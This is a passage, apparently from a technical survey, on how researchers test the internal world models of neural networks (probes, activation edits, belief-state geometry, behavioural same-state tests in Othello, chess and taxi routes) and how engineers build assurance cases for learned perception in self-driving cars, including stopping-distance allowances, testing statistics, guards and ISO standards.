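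The internal state also has to change correctly. Two histories that support the same belief should lead to the same expectations, even if they look different. Histories that support different beliefs should stay distinct even if they make the next observation equally likely, because a later observation may depend on the difference. If pedestrians sometimes leave, the probability that one is present should fall between frames even without new evidence.

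A system's internal state can be correct without matching an engineer's description of the world. The card-handling robot in the example from Rosas and colleagues can have a perfect internal model even if it does not know which red card is the ace of hearts. A test that penalized the robot for not identifying the ace would be measuring the limits of its sensor.

### Reading a variable from the activations

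To test for a variable that changes over time, such as the position of the pieces in a game, a researcher can use linear probes in four steps:

1. Collect sequences with a known value of the variable at each step, run the system on them and save the activations.
2. Fit a probe to the activations from some of the sequences.
3. Test it on the others, including conditions absent from the probe's training data, such as longer games.
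4. Repeat the procedure with controls that should fail.

The controls are necessary because a probe can learn a task by itself, whatever the network has learned. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. The researcher replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones. If the probe learns those nearly as well, its success with the real labels is weak evidence about the network. Probing an untrained copy of the network, or the raw inputs, checks for the same problem.

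Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained transformers of about 25 million parameters on lists of moves from Othello, which is played on a board of 64 squares. Each player must place a disc so that it encloses a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the player's colour. The transformers received only the moves, not the board. The team scored probes for the board position on a scale where 0 is the score for always naming each square's most common content and 1 means no mistakes.

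Under the standard rules, a linear probe scored 0.975 on the trained network and 0.792 on the raw moves, so training had made the board much easier to read. In a version without flipping, the probe scored 1.000 on both the trained network and an untrained one. Every game in that version fills the board in the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its colour. Without the untrained network for comparison, the perfect score would have looked like evidence of an excellent world model.

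### Changing the variable and checking the output

A probe can pass its controls even if the network doesn't use the variable. To test whether it does, the researcher changes the activations until the probe reads a different value, runs the remaining layers, and compares the output with what would be correct if the world had changed in that way. The comparison has to cover the whole output, because an edit can produce the intended change and still damage everything else.

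The method became well known through Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on Othello moves and described in 2023. They used a probe to read the board position from the model's activations and then to edit those activations. The model's predicted moves shifted towards moves that were legal on the edited board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe is enough to read the board if its labels mark each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white.

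Brodjian and colleagues repeated the experiment with several sets of rules. Their simplest edit was

z* = z + W⁺ · (s* − (W·z + b))

Here z is the list of activations, W·z + b is the probe's reading and s* is the desired reading. W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, gives the smallest change in the activations that produces s*. The team also tried weaker and stronger versions of each edit. They measured success by

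edit index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

where d_old is the distance from the model's new prediction to the correct output for the original board, and d_new is the distance to the correct output for the edited board. The index runs from −1, if the edit changes nothing, to +1, if the prediction fits the edited board exactly.

| Version of Othello | Probe on raw moves | Probe on trained network | Edit index |
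|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 |
| Discs go next to one's own colour, with flipping | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 |
| The same, without flipping | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, without flipping | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 |

Editing failed in the two versions with the most readable boards. The failure makes sense in the checkerboard version, because no training game showed what would happen if a square held the other colour. It is more surprising in the version above that one in the table, since the legal moves there still depend on the colours.

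When one kind of edit fails to control a model, another may still work. The team also trained networks on Rayworld, in which two discs move across a plane and the model receives each frame as a single row of brightness values. Edits along the probe's directions failed for the discs' positions, with an index of −0.10 in the standard version. The researchers then trained a second network to predict the activations from the true positions. Overwriting the activations with its output worked, with an index of +0.59. The middle layers apparently contain a rough picture of the next frame, which the second network had learned to produce. The model seems to predict by shifting recent frames, without computing where the discs are.

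### Comparing activations with the exact belief state

The Othello and Rayworld experiments don't test for uncertainty. Such a test needs a process simple enough that researchers can calculate the correct belief after every observation. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. At each step, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits a letter, A, B or C. Each state emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

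An observer who starts without information and sees an A should assign 85% probability to the first state. A second A raises this to 97%. If the second letter is a B instead, the correct probabilities are 36% for the first state, 59% for the second and 5% for the third.

The team trained a small transformer, with four layers of 64 activations each, to predict the next letter. They then calculated the exact belief for every possible input sequence and fitted a linear regression from the activations to the beliefs. The exact beliefs form an intricate fractal when plotted in a triangle with one corner per state, and the regression recovered this fractal from the activations. It still did so when the team fitted it to 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, all the predicted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

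Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that Mess3's belief states and next-letter probabilities are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe can tell which of them a network encodes. Shai and colleagues' other process avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ, and many of its 36 belief states predict the same next bit but different later ones. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the exact beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-bit predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that it needed only for later predictions. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers.

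In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the same Mess3 network uses its beliefs, which Shai and colleagues had not done. The result depended on how they fitted the probe. A probe fitted with ordinary regression read the beliefs almost perfectly, but editing the activations along its directions barely changed the output. A probe fitted with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, had a reading error about 42 times larger, but edits along its directions changed the output mostly as they should. The error in the output after these edits was about 110 times smaller than after edits with the ordinary probe.

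The formula for the weights explains why. If the researcher describes the activations by their principal directions, which are uncorrelated with each other, the probe gives each direction the weight

w = c / (v + λ/n)

where c is the direction's covariance with the target, v is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero. Suppose the network uses a direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and ignores another with a variance of 0.0001 and an accidental covariance of 0.0005. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.5 and 5, so the ignored direction dominates the probe. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights are about 0.5 and 0.05.

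Testing a probe on held-out data does not always reveal the problem, because the ordinary Mess3 probe also beat the ridge probe on sequences it had not been fitted to. Emneby and colleagues looked for people's birth years in the activations of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and copied the relevant component from one person's name to another's. When they copied along the ordinary probe's direction, the squared error against the intended decade was 13.7, the same as with no change. The ridge probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction trained specifically to change the output. Some of the failures that researchers attribute to a network may therefore come from their probes.

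The Mess3 edits came just before the output, so they show that the belief controls the next prediction, but not how the network updates that belief. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets a stricter test. The states a researcher finds in the activations must also reproduce the process's transitions between states on held-out sequences.

Balcells and colleagues extended the belief test to six open language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They prompted each with 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly invented and so unlikely to be in the training data. Linear probes recovered the exact beliefs with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process, while R² was very low for shuffled beliefs. The researchers then replaced the belief in the activations at the last ten letters. Each model's next prediction moved to the one the new belief implied, often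 with about the same accuracy as the unedited model's predictions, whereas inserting a random belief had no such effect.

The models did not fully use their beliefs. On four representative processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted only as accurately as a simple predictor that uses the last 4 to 11 letters, although the model's activations contained enough information to do better. The team also could not establish whether the parts of a belief that matter only for later letters influence the model's later predictions.

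### Same state, same future

A tester without access to a model's activations can still compare its behaviour after different histories. Checking only whether each next step is legal is not enough. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

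Their alternative rests on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the theory of formal languages. It implies that two states are different exactly when some sequence of steps is possible from one and not from the other. This leads to two tests:

- Same state: take two histories that lead to the same state, and check that the model accepts the same continuations after both. A single difference fails the pair.
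- Different states: take histories that lead to different states, find the shortest continuations that are possible after only one of them, and check how many of these the model also accepts after only that one.

To count as accepted, each step of a continuation must get a probability above a threshold, which was 1% in the main experiments.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each example gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east", and the model had to predict the next direction. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, one from routes that would be shortest under varied traffic conditions, and one from random walks.

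| Training routes | Parameters | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 89 million | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest in varied traffic | 1.5 billion | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 1.5 billion | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

All three models look excellent by the usual measures. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. But when the researchers simulated detours, such as those caused by closed roads, by replacing 10% of its turns with other legal ones, it completed only 8% of its journeys. The model trained on random walks still completed 97% when half its turns were replaced.

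The team also reconstructed the street map that each model's directions implied, adding a false street only when no real one could explain a direction. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To check whether occasional errors could have caused this, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

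### Tests away from familiar data

Later work has looked for situations in which a patchwork of rules and a real model of the world would behave differently. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained a model on planetary orbits, fine-tuned it on a few examples that gave the force on the planet at each point, and examined how it extrapolated. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed few examples to recover his law of gravity, in which the force falls with the square of the distance. The model predicted orbits very well, but the formula that best described its predicted forces made no physical sense.

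This is weaker evidence of incoherence than the impossible map. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, so good predictions do not require any notion of force. The model had not found Newton's explanation, but it could have had a consistent geometric one.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched directly for failures in 24 chess models of 86 million parameters each. The models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games. The strongest attack played White and always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. It forced an illegal move in 97 to 99% of games against the models trained on 10 million random games.

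One model trained on 16 million human games had a much lower failure rate, just under 39%, when the test games started from openings in its training data. After 30 random moves by each player, the rate rose to 86%. The model had apparently avoided errors by steering the game back to familiar positions. Unlike Vafa and colleagues' tests, this test needs no probability threshold, because a single illegal move proves that the model has not learned the rules.

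Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the board positions their probes recovered have little influence on most of the models' moves. When they chose White's moves to confuse the probe, the models trained on large datasets still made illegal moves, but in 81 to 98% of those cases the probe's board correctly showed that the move was illegal. However, the probes read only the last layer, so this result does not rule out that the models used the board in earlier layers. In Brodjian and colleagues' Othello network, edits to the board worked best in the middle layers and failed in the later ones, where the network had already turned the board into a list of moves.

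Planning models show a similar mismatch between activations and output. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on plans for tasks such as stacking blocks. Linear probes of the activations could distinguish possible from impossible actions at a given point in a plan, even in models whose output probabilities separated them poorly. The probes recovered only some facts about the blocks. Models generally did better when trained on random sequences of actions that covered many situations than when trained on optimal plans.

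Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested whether models infer what follows from what they have learned. If "right" always undoes "left" and a left turn leads from state 2 to state 1, then a right turn must lead from 1 back to 2. They built worlds of 1,024 states with rules of this kind and withheld 5% of the transitions, all of which followed from the rest. Small transformers trained in the usual way, with every intermediate state visible, perfectly learned the transitions they had been shown but did no better than chance on the withheld ones. Increasing the number of parameters from 0.3 million to 10 million did not help.

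Training on the same paths worked much better when the team hid the intermediate states, so that the model had to combine two actions internally. Accuracy on the withheld transitions then averaged 96% for three kinds of rule, but the model still did not learn the rule that repeating an action several times leads back to the start. In one test, accuracy was 95% for transitions that followed directly from the training data but 49% for those that required the model to infer another withheld transition first. Training on paths of four actions raised the 49% to 95%.

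The team found the same pattern in language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on relationships between people from the Wikidata database, with the names changed. One task was to infer a person's predecessor from facts about successors, and another was to infer grandparents from facts about parents. Models fine-tuned on sentences that named every intermediate person inferred about 1% of the withheld facts. Those fine-tuned on sentences that left out the person in between, such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", averaged 45% on predecessors and successors and 73% on grandparents.

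### Whether these models have world models

People who believe that such models understand their surroundings point out that nobody gave Othello-GPT a board or Shai and colleagues' network a table of beliefs. Each network developed its own because it was useful for prediction. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued more generally that predicting the next word well requires understanding the reality behind it.

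Sceptics raise two objections. First, a probe may find information that the system never uses. Vision-language models, for example, sometimes encode a colour without using it. Second, the system may consist of many narrow rules that happen to agree on familiar data. A 2024 analysis described Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics".

High probe scores cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect them. Interventions can test whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. When researchers edit the board encoded in a network trained on standard Othello, its predicted moves change to match, so the network must use that encoding. But a collection of narrow rules that take the board as input would also respond to such an edit, so testing for those rules requires unusual situations.

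Vafa and colleagues ran this test on two Othello models from the 2023 study, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games. The two did about equally well on legal moves and on probes for the board. But the championship model treated most pairs of histories with the same board differently, and it made illegal moves as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves on it. The model trained on random games passed both tests almost perfectly. A model of expert play may give bad moves a low probability even when it represents them as legal, which would lower its score on the same-state test but would not explain the illegal moves.

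For Othello under the standard rules, the evidence indicates that networks trained on random games have a usable internal board, while the one trained on championship games has something closer to a patchwork. The taxi models trained on shortest routes are also closer to a patchwork. All of these networks were transformers, so training data and rules matter more here than the type of network.

Brodjian and colleagues' explanation is that a network needs to keep only the smallest summary of the past that is sufficient for good predictions, and this summary can leave out much of the world state. If a network already predicts almost perfectly, a larger one doesn't need to keep more. They tested the idea by showing each Rayworld frame from a new viewpoint, which they revealed to the network only after it had processed the earlier frames. A summary in the form of shifted pictures was then no longer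 enough. In the version with eight brightness values per frame, the edit index for the discs' positions rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain disappeared when the part of the network that drew the next frame had access to the whole history.

A more useful question is therefore which facts a model tracks, in which situations, and which of its outputs depend on them. The answers so far come mostly from small networks and from open models of at most 9 billion parameters. However, Vafa and colleagues also applied their behavioural tests to GPT-4, the strongest model in their study. It solved every seating puzzle when the clues determined the full arrangement, but it treated two equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time. Today's leading models are far more capable, so that figure is weak evidence about them.

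### Why the tests need a known true state

Each method depends on information that a tester seldom has outside a game or simulation. A probe requires labels for the variable, an intervention requires the correct output for a world that did not occur, and a belief test requires the exact probabilities of the hidden process. Shai and colleagues expect these probabilities to become impossible to compute as processes grow and inputs get longer. They also note that even for a board game, a full belief state has more dimensions than a network layer has activations, so a network would have to compress it in some unknown way.

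The problem is harder for agents that work with web pages, e-mail or conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict such environments, notes that text descriptions of them are ambiguous and that an action rarely has a single correct result. A user who replies "fine" to a proposed meeting might be agreeing or might be irritated, and no record shows which.

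A tester can still check parts of the internal state. A second instrument can supply the true value of a single variable, such as the distance to the car ahead, and a simulator can supply many more, provided that it resembles the real setting closely enough. (How far such partial evidence can support a decision to deploy a system is a matter for the section on safety arguments.)

The same-state test requires the least knowledge from the tester, who must know that two histories are equivalent but not which state they lead to. For example, an office assistant might receive the messages "Ana is away on Monday" and "the budget is due on Friday" in either order. The tester can require the same plans in both cases without defining everything the assistant should believe about the office. If the plans differ, the assistant's internal state depends on something other than the facts. Matching plans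 may still both be wrong, so the tester also needs pairs of histories that differ in a fact that should change the plan.

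## Arguing that the internal world model is good enough to act on

Tests of a system's sensors, software and activations each supply part of the evidence. Somebody then has to decide whether the combined evidence justifies letting the system act. In aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries, engineers write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

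*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how to build an assurance case. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings, such as "the brakes slow the car by at least 6 m/s²". Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment that supports a claim, such as a record of brake tests. The argument explains why the evidence is sufficient and how smaller claims combine to support a single top claim about the whole system. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are facts that would undermine a claim. For example, if all the brake tests took place on dry roads, the claim may not hold in rain.

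### The model first, then the actions

*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) divides the safety case for a self-driving car or similar system into two parts. Engineers first show that the internal world model stays accurate as the world changes, and then that the system's actions are safe given that model. A conventionally built guard can check the actions, but nobody can write an exact specification for recognizing a pedestrian, so most of the difficulty is in showing that the model is accurate.

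Jha and colleagues require the model to be "safely approximate" rather than exact, meaning that any action that looks safe in the model is also safe in the world. Some actions that are safe in the world may still look unsafe in the model. If the model places a parked van a metre too close, the car brakes a little early, but if it places the van a metre too far away, the car may hit it. The model can also include objects that might exist. When a truck hides part of the road, the software can add a low-probability "ghost" vehicle behind it, so that the car slows down until it has a clear view.

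Safety rules refer to pedestrians, lanes and distances, so the model has to represent these in a form that a monitor can read. A network that encodes them only in its activations does not meet this condition, even if a probe can find them.

### Why checking actions against a wrong model gives false comfort

A guard that shares the planner's model will approve a path through a pedestrian whom the model has missed. A model can also be dangerously wrong about a pedestrian it includes. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. According to Jha and colleagues' summary of the official investigation, the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. Her lidar classification then switched between "vehicle" and "other", and later between "bicycle" and "unknown". Whenever her classification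 changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when it predicted her path. The car therefore detected her for several seconds without recognizing that she was crossing in front of it.

A monitor that checked the car's path against this model could have worked as designed and still approved the path. If every check relied on the model, even thousands of approved actions provide no evidence about whether the model is accurate.

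### A stopping distance with a 3 m allowance

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The distance it needs is

v·t + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m

If the car's estimate of the distance can be up to 3 m too long, an obstacle at an estimated 29.25 m may really be only 26.25 m away. The car must therefore start its braking response at an estimated 29.25 m. If the estimate is 5 m too long instead, the car is 2 m short of the distance it needs to stop and hits the obstacle at 4.9 m/s, or about 18 km/h.

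The 3 m has to cover every source of error together. In their proof for the self-steering aircraft, Pinto and colleagues use the rule that error bounds add up, which is the triangle inequality again. For the car, a measurement error of 1.5 m and a delay of 0.1 s in processing the image would use up the whole allowance, because the car travels 1.5 m in that time. (If the reaction time already includes the delay, it does not count twice.)

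### What supports the 3 m

Part of the support can come from geometry. The pair of cameras in the earlier example, 0.5 m apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, records a disparity of 19.0 pixels for an obstacle at 26.25 m and 17.1 pixels for one at 29.25 m. The claim about 3 m therefore becomes a claim that, at this range, the software never underestimates the disparity by more than 1.95 pixels. Engineers can examine that claim directly by checking how well the cameras are aligned and how accurate the matching is. They can also look for defeaters, such as a fence with identical posts, which may cause the software to match the wrong posts and misjudge the disparity by many pixels.

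The rest has to come from tests. If an excessive error occurs with probability p in each approach to an obstacle, the chance of seeing none in n independent approaches is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n·p is about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. The 95% limit of 3/n in the sensor tests, known as the rule of three, comes from this calculation.

| Independent approaches without an excessive error | Rate that they rule out with 95% confidence |
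|---|---|
| 300 | More than 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | More than 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | More than 1 in a million |

The trials must be independent. At 12 frames a second, a camera records 3,000 frames in just over four minutes, but if they all show the same approach, they count as roughly one trial. Each condition also needs enough trials. If only 30 of the 3,000 approaches were in heavy rain, the tests rule out only rates of excessive error above 1 in 10 in those conditions. A single excessive error raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and a change to the software may mean starting the tests again.

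Testing alone cannot show that self-driving cars meet the fatal accident rate society expects of vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby put that rate in the United States at a little over 10 per billion miles. To show that a self-driving car stays below 10 per billion, a company would need 300 million miles without a fatal accident. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to drive that far. Showing a rate ten times lower would take the same fleet 137 years.

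Commercial aircraft face an even stricter target, about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and regulators still certify them. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that understanding the design provides the confidence that testing alone cannot. If a system runs for n hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another n. If engineers already have good reason to be 95% confident that it contains no relevant faults, the same n hours make another 10n without failure likely. A manufacturer can then begin with a few aircraft and use each year's experience to support confidence in the next year's operation. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this reasoning applies to learned components, because the initial confidence has to come from knowing why the system works.

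### Guards, second models and limits on use

A system can depend less on its main model if it has a simple guard with its own sensors, such as an emergency brake controlled by radar. Engineers can verify the guard by conventional methods, and it can still work when the main model has missed the obstacle. But a crude guard brakes late and hard, may react to harmless objects and covers few kinds of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at junctions. A guard can also interfere with a good plan. Jha and colleagues describe a car that moves over to leave room for a cyclist and is then steered back by a lane-keeping guard.

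Simple guards work best when the safe region is simple too. A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace needs only a conventional navigation system to enforce the limit. Sometimes designers can change the task to make such a guard possible, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle its own track.

A second world model, built by different software or from different sensors, can detect hazards earlier and allow gentler responses. But multiplying the two models' failure rates does not reliably give the chance that both fail. Bloomfield and Rushby call that calculation naive, because some scenes are hard for every system. Fog, for example, can impair both a camera and a lidar. When the two models disagree, the guard's model may also be the wrong one.

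Testing the second system on the cases the main model gets wrong is more informative. Suppose the main model makes an excessive distance error in 1 of 1,000 approaches, and the second system catches 99% of those errors. Together they fail in 1 of 100,000 approaches. By the rule of three, the second system would have to catch all of 300 such errors to support the 99% figure. Waiting for that many errors to occur would take about 300,000 approaches, so engineers would have to stage most of them and show that the staged errors resemble real ones.

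Limits on operating conditions reduce what the case has to prove. A car that drives itself only on motorways in daylight needs no evidence about unlit junctions, but it needs a reliable way to detect that it has left a motorway or that daylight is fading. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest going further and using several guards, each covering one narrow situation. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while cameras that look farther ahead, combined with gentle slowing, might suit an open motorway. The detector that chooses between them would need its own assurance.

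These protections can be combined, as in nuclear power plants. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a thoroughly verified shutdown system acts if both fail. In a car, the main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. An emergency brake would stop the car abruptly at the last moment. A safety system between the two could treat the object as an unknown obstruction and change lanes early. The case only has to show that this middle system makes emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable, not that it is always right.

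### Predicting the next observation

Most perception software works from images to objects. Jha and colleagues recommend reversing this with predictive processing, in which the internal world model predicts what the sensors will record:

1. The software moves the model forward to the time of the next frame.
2. It predicts what each sensor's software should report, such as a list of objects and their positions.
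3. It calculates the prediction error, the difference between the prediction and the actual report.
4. If the error is small, it adjusts the model slightly, relying more on the prediction or on the sensor depending on which is more accurate.
5. If the error is large, it treats the result as a warning and starts a slower process to find the cause.

The slower process can discount a sensor's readings, correct the model or change the car's situation, for instance by moving into the shade of a truck when the sun dazzles the cameras. Suppose a van has a picture of a bicycle on its rear doors. From a distance, the camera's software correctly reports a van, but closer up it reports a bicycle. The sudden change causes a large prediction error, and the slower process can infer that the object is still a van because bicycles are not allowed on the motorway. Prediction errors can also reveal an object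 that the detector does not recognize, such as an overturned truck, if it hides cars that were visible a moment ago.

The method fails when a wrong model predicts the same observations as the right one. Jha and colleagues imagine a system that cannot detect red cars. Its model contains no red cars, so it doesn't predict any, and its sensors' software doesn't report any. The prediction error stays small until the collision. The system cannot tell a road with a red car from a road without one, even if the camera recorded the car perfectly, because it compares its predictions only with what the faulty software reports.

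The 3 m error can be just as invisible. At 15 m/s and 12 frames a second, the car moves 1.25 m between frames. If an obstacle is 40 m away and the car's estimate is 43 m, the model predicts 41.75 m for the next frame. The real distance is then 38.75 m, but a sensor that always adds 3 m reads 41.75 m, so the prediction matches the reading in every frame.

An error of 10% is easier to detect, but only slightly. The sensor reports 44 m and then 42.63 m, where the model predicted 42.75 m. If the software also estimates how fast obstacles move, it can attribute the 0.12 m difference to the obstacle approaching at 1.5 m/s. The prediction error then disappears while the car's speed is constant. When the car brakes, the obstacle appears to slow down at the same time, which could reveal the fault, but the car may already have started braking too late.

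Developers therefore have to find lasting faults of this kind before deployment. Jha and colleagues propose feeding the system images from a simulated world and comparing the model it builds with that world. They consider a few million simulated miles enough for reasonable assurance, since the aim is to find general faults rather than every rare event. In a talk of the same title, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2022) add that the errors must be few and must not persist over many frames. The test can reveal only faults that the simulator reproduces, so developers also need real recordings with independently measured distances. A different kind of sensor also helps, because radar detects a red car as easily as a blue one.

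The 2020 paper is conceptual and includes no experiment. It gives good reasons to record prediction errors and act on large ones, but doesn't estimate how many dangerous errors this would catch.

### A short claim structure for the example

The top claim might be that the car starts to brake in time for a stationary obstacle in its lane when driving at up to 15 m/s on dry roads in daylight. The action part of the case has to establish the reaction time and the braking. The part about the internal world model needs at least five claims.

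| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient channel: the images determine the distance to within the allowance | The disparity calculation, and recordings of targets at measured distances | A dark, smooth obstacle on which the software finds no points to match |
| Faithful pipeline: processing preserves the disparity and is the same in the car as in the tests | The same files run through both versions, and disparities measured before and after each step | An update that shrinks the images by half, so that the limit of 1.95 pixels becomes 0.98 |
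| Correct representation: the model contains the obstacle, at the right distance, and keeps it when something hides it | Comparison with measured distances over whole sequences, including unusual objects and broken correlations | Large errors for one kind of object, such as low trailers |
| Honest uncertainty: if the error could exceed 3 m, the system reports a wider range or "unknown" | A count, for each condition, of how often the true distance lies within the reported range | Ranges that stay narrow in glare |
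| Actual use: the braking decision depends on the estimate and its uncertainty | Simulations in which testers change only the estimate and check that braking starts earlier or later to match | A planner that brakes because it remembers the location |

All five claims have to hold, so the doubts about each add up. If the engineers are 99% confident in each claim, their confidence in all five together could be as low as 95%. Extra evidence for one claim cannot make up for weak evidence for another. For example, a perfect distance estimate is useless if the planner ignores it.

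Information about uncertainty is easily lost when one component passes its results to another. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a written contract for each such interface. A perception component that reports a pedestrian should also report its evidence, where and for how long the result is valid, how uncertain it is, and the conditions under which it should be reliable. If those conditions do not hold, the component should report that its output is unknown or degraded.

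The case also has to remain true in service. In Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues' *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), a claim reopens for review when a monitor finds that one of its assumptions no longer holds. The paper implements only the design stage of this scheme, for a robot that inspects nuclear stores. (The section on calibration drift covers how to detect such changes.)

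### What current standards ask about perception

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has long covered faults in a car's electronics in its ISO 26262 series of standards. But a camera with no fault can still mislead the car when the sun dazzles it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers this kind of hazard. It lists the inability to perceive the environment correctly and poor robustness to variations in sensor data as possible causes of dangerous behaviour. The optical properties of the windscreen can also be relevant. The standard gives guidance on finding the conditions that trigger such failures, verifying the sensing separately from the planning, setting criteria for the remaining risk, and evaluating both known and unknown scenarios.

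ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both sets of rules to AI. It explains that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk. Instead, it sets out principles for an assurance argument specific to each project, with guidance on data, testing and periodic re-evaluation during operation. The developer of the car in the example would therefore have to choose and justify the 3 m figure.

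Both documents are still current in December 2026, but their successors are in development. The next edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the working-draft stage on 3 July. On 7 October, ISO registered the first parts of a new series of full standards, numbered 8800. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology. In June, ISO also began a separate report, which the German standards body DIN lists as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. It may eventually help developers choose measurements.

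In June, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, which explains how to apply ISO 14971, the existing risk management standard for medical devices, to devices that use machine learning. It excludes large language models and generative AI. It adds no requirements to ISO 14971, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). The British standards body BSI lists training data, bias, autonomy and model drift among the risks the document covers. These risks relate to perception indirectly. For example, pulse oximeter errors that vary with skin colour can enter a diagnostic model through its training data.

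### Whether anyone can assure learned perception

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that strong assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component works, and that nobody has this for a large trained network. Small changes to an image can change a classifier's answer completely. Mathematical guarantees against this have not scaled to the object detectors in cars, and a detector that gives stable answers can still be wrong. Continued testing also seems to keep turning up new rare and difficult scenes.

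On the opposing view, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, careful development, analysis and testing can justify some confidence in the learned component itself. There is evidence for this in narrow cases. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves note that formal methods can verify small networks, and they cite work that verified some properties of lane detection. Zheng and colleagues point to statistical methods that put different limits on perception errors in different situations. Even so, in addition to the network, their own proposal requires an explicit model of objects and their relations that other software can check, and a monitor that can hand control to a simpler, verified controller.

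Much of the disagreement depends on the failure rate in question. Together, 3,000 independent successes and a sound geometric argument are good support for the claim that the distance error exceeds 3 m in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches under stated conditions, even if a network does the matching. But no feasible test can come close to supporting a claim of one dangerous failure in a billion hours, and large networks are not yet understood well enough to make up for the missing evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby are right about claims of that strength. A developer who needs such a low failure rate should make a modest claim for the learned perception and back it with independent protection. Where errors do not threaten lives, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistical testing may contribute adequate assurance.

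*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) concluded that language models have "no world model at all", although it allowed that implicit models might emerge in training. In 2026, Balcells, Lee and colleagues found and edited belief states in six open language models. Their results contradict the paper's conclusion, at least for simple hidden processes whose exact probabilities the researchers knew.

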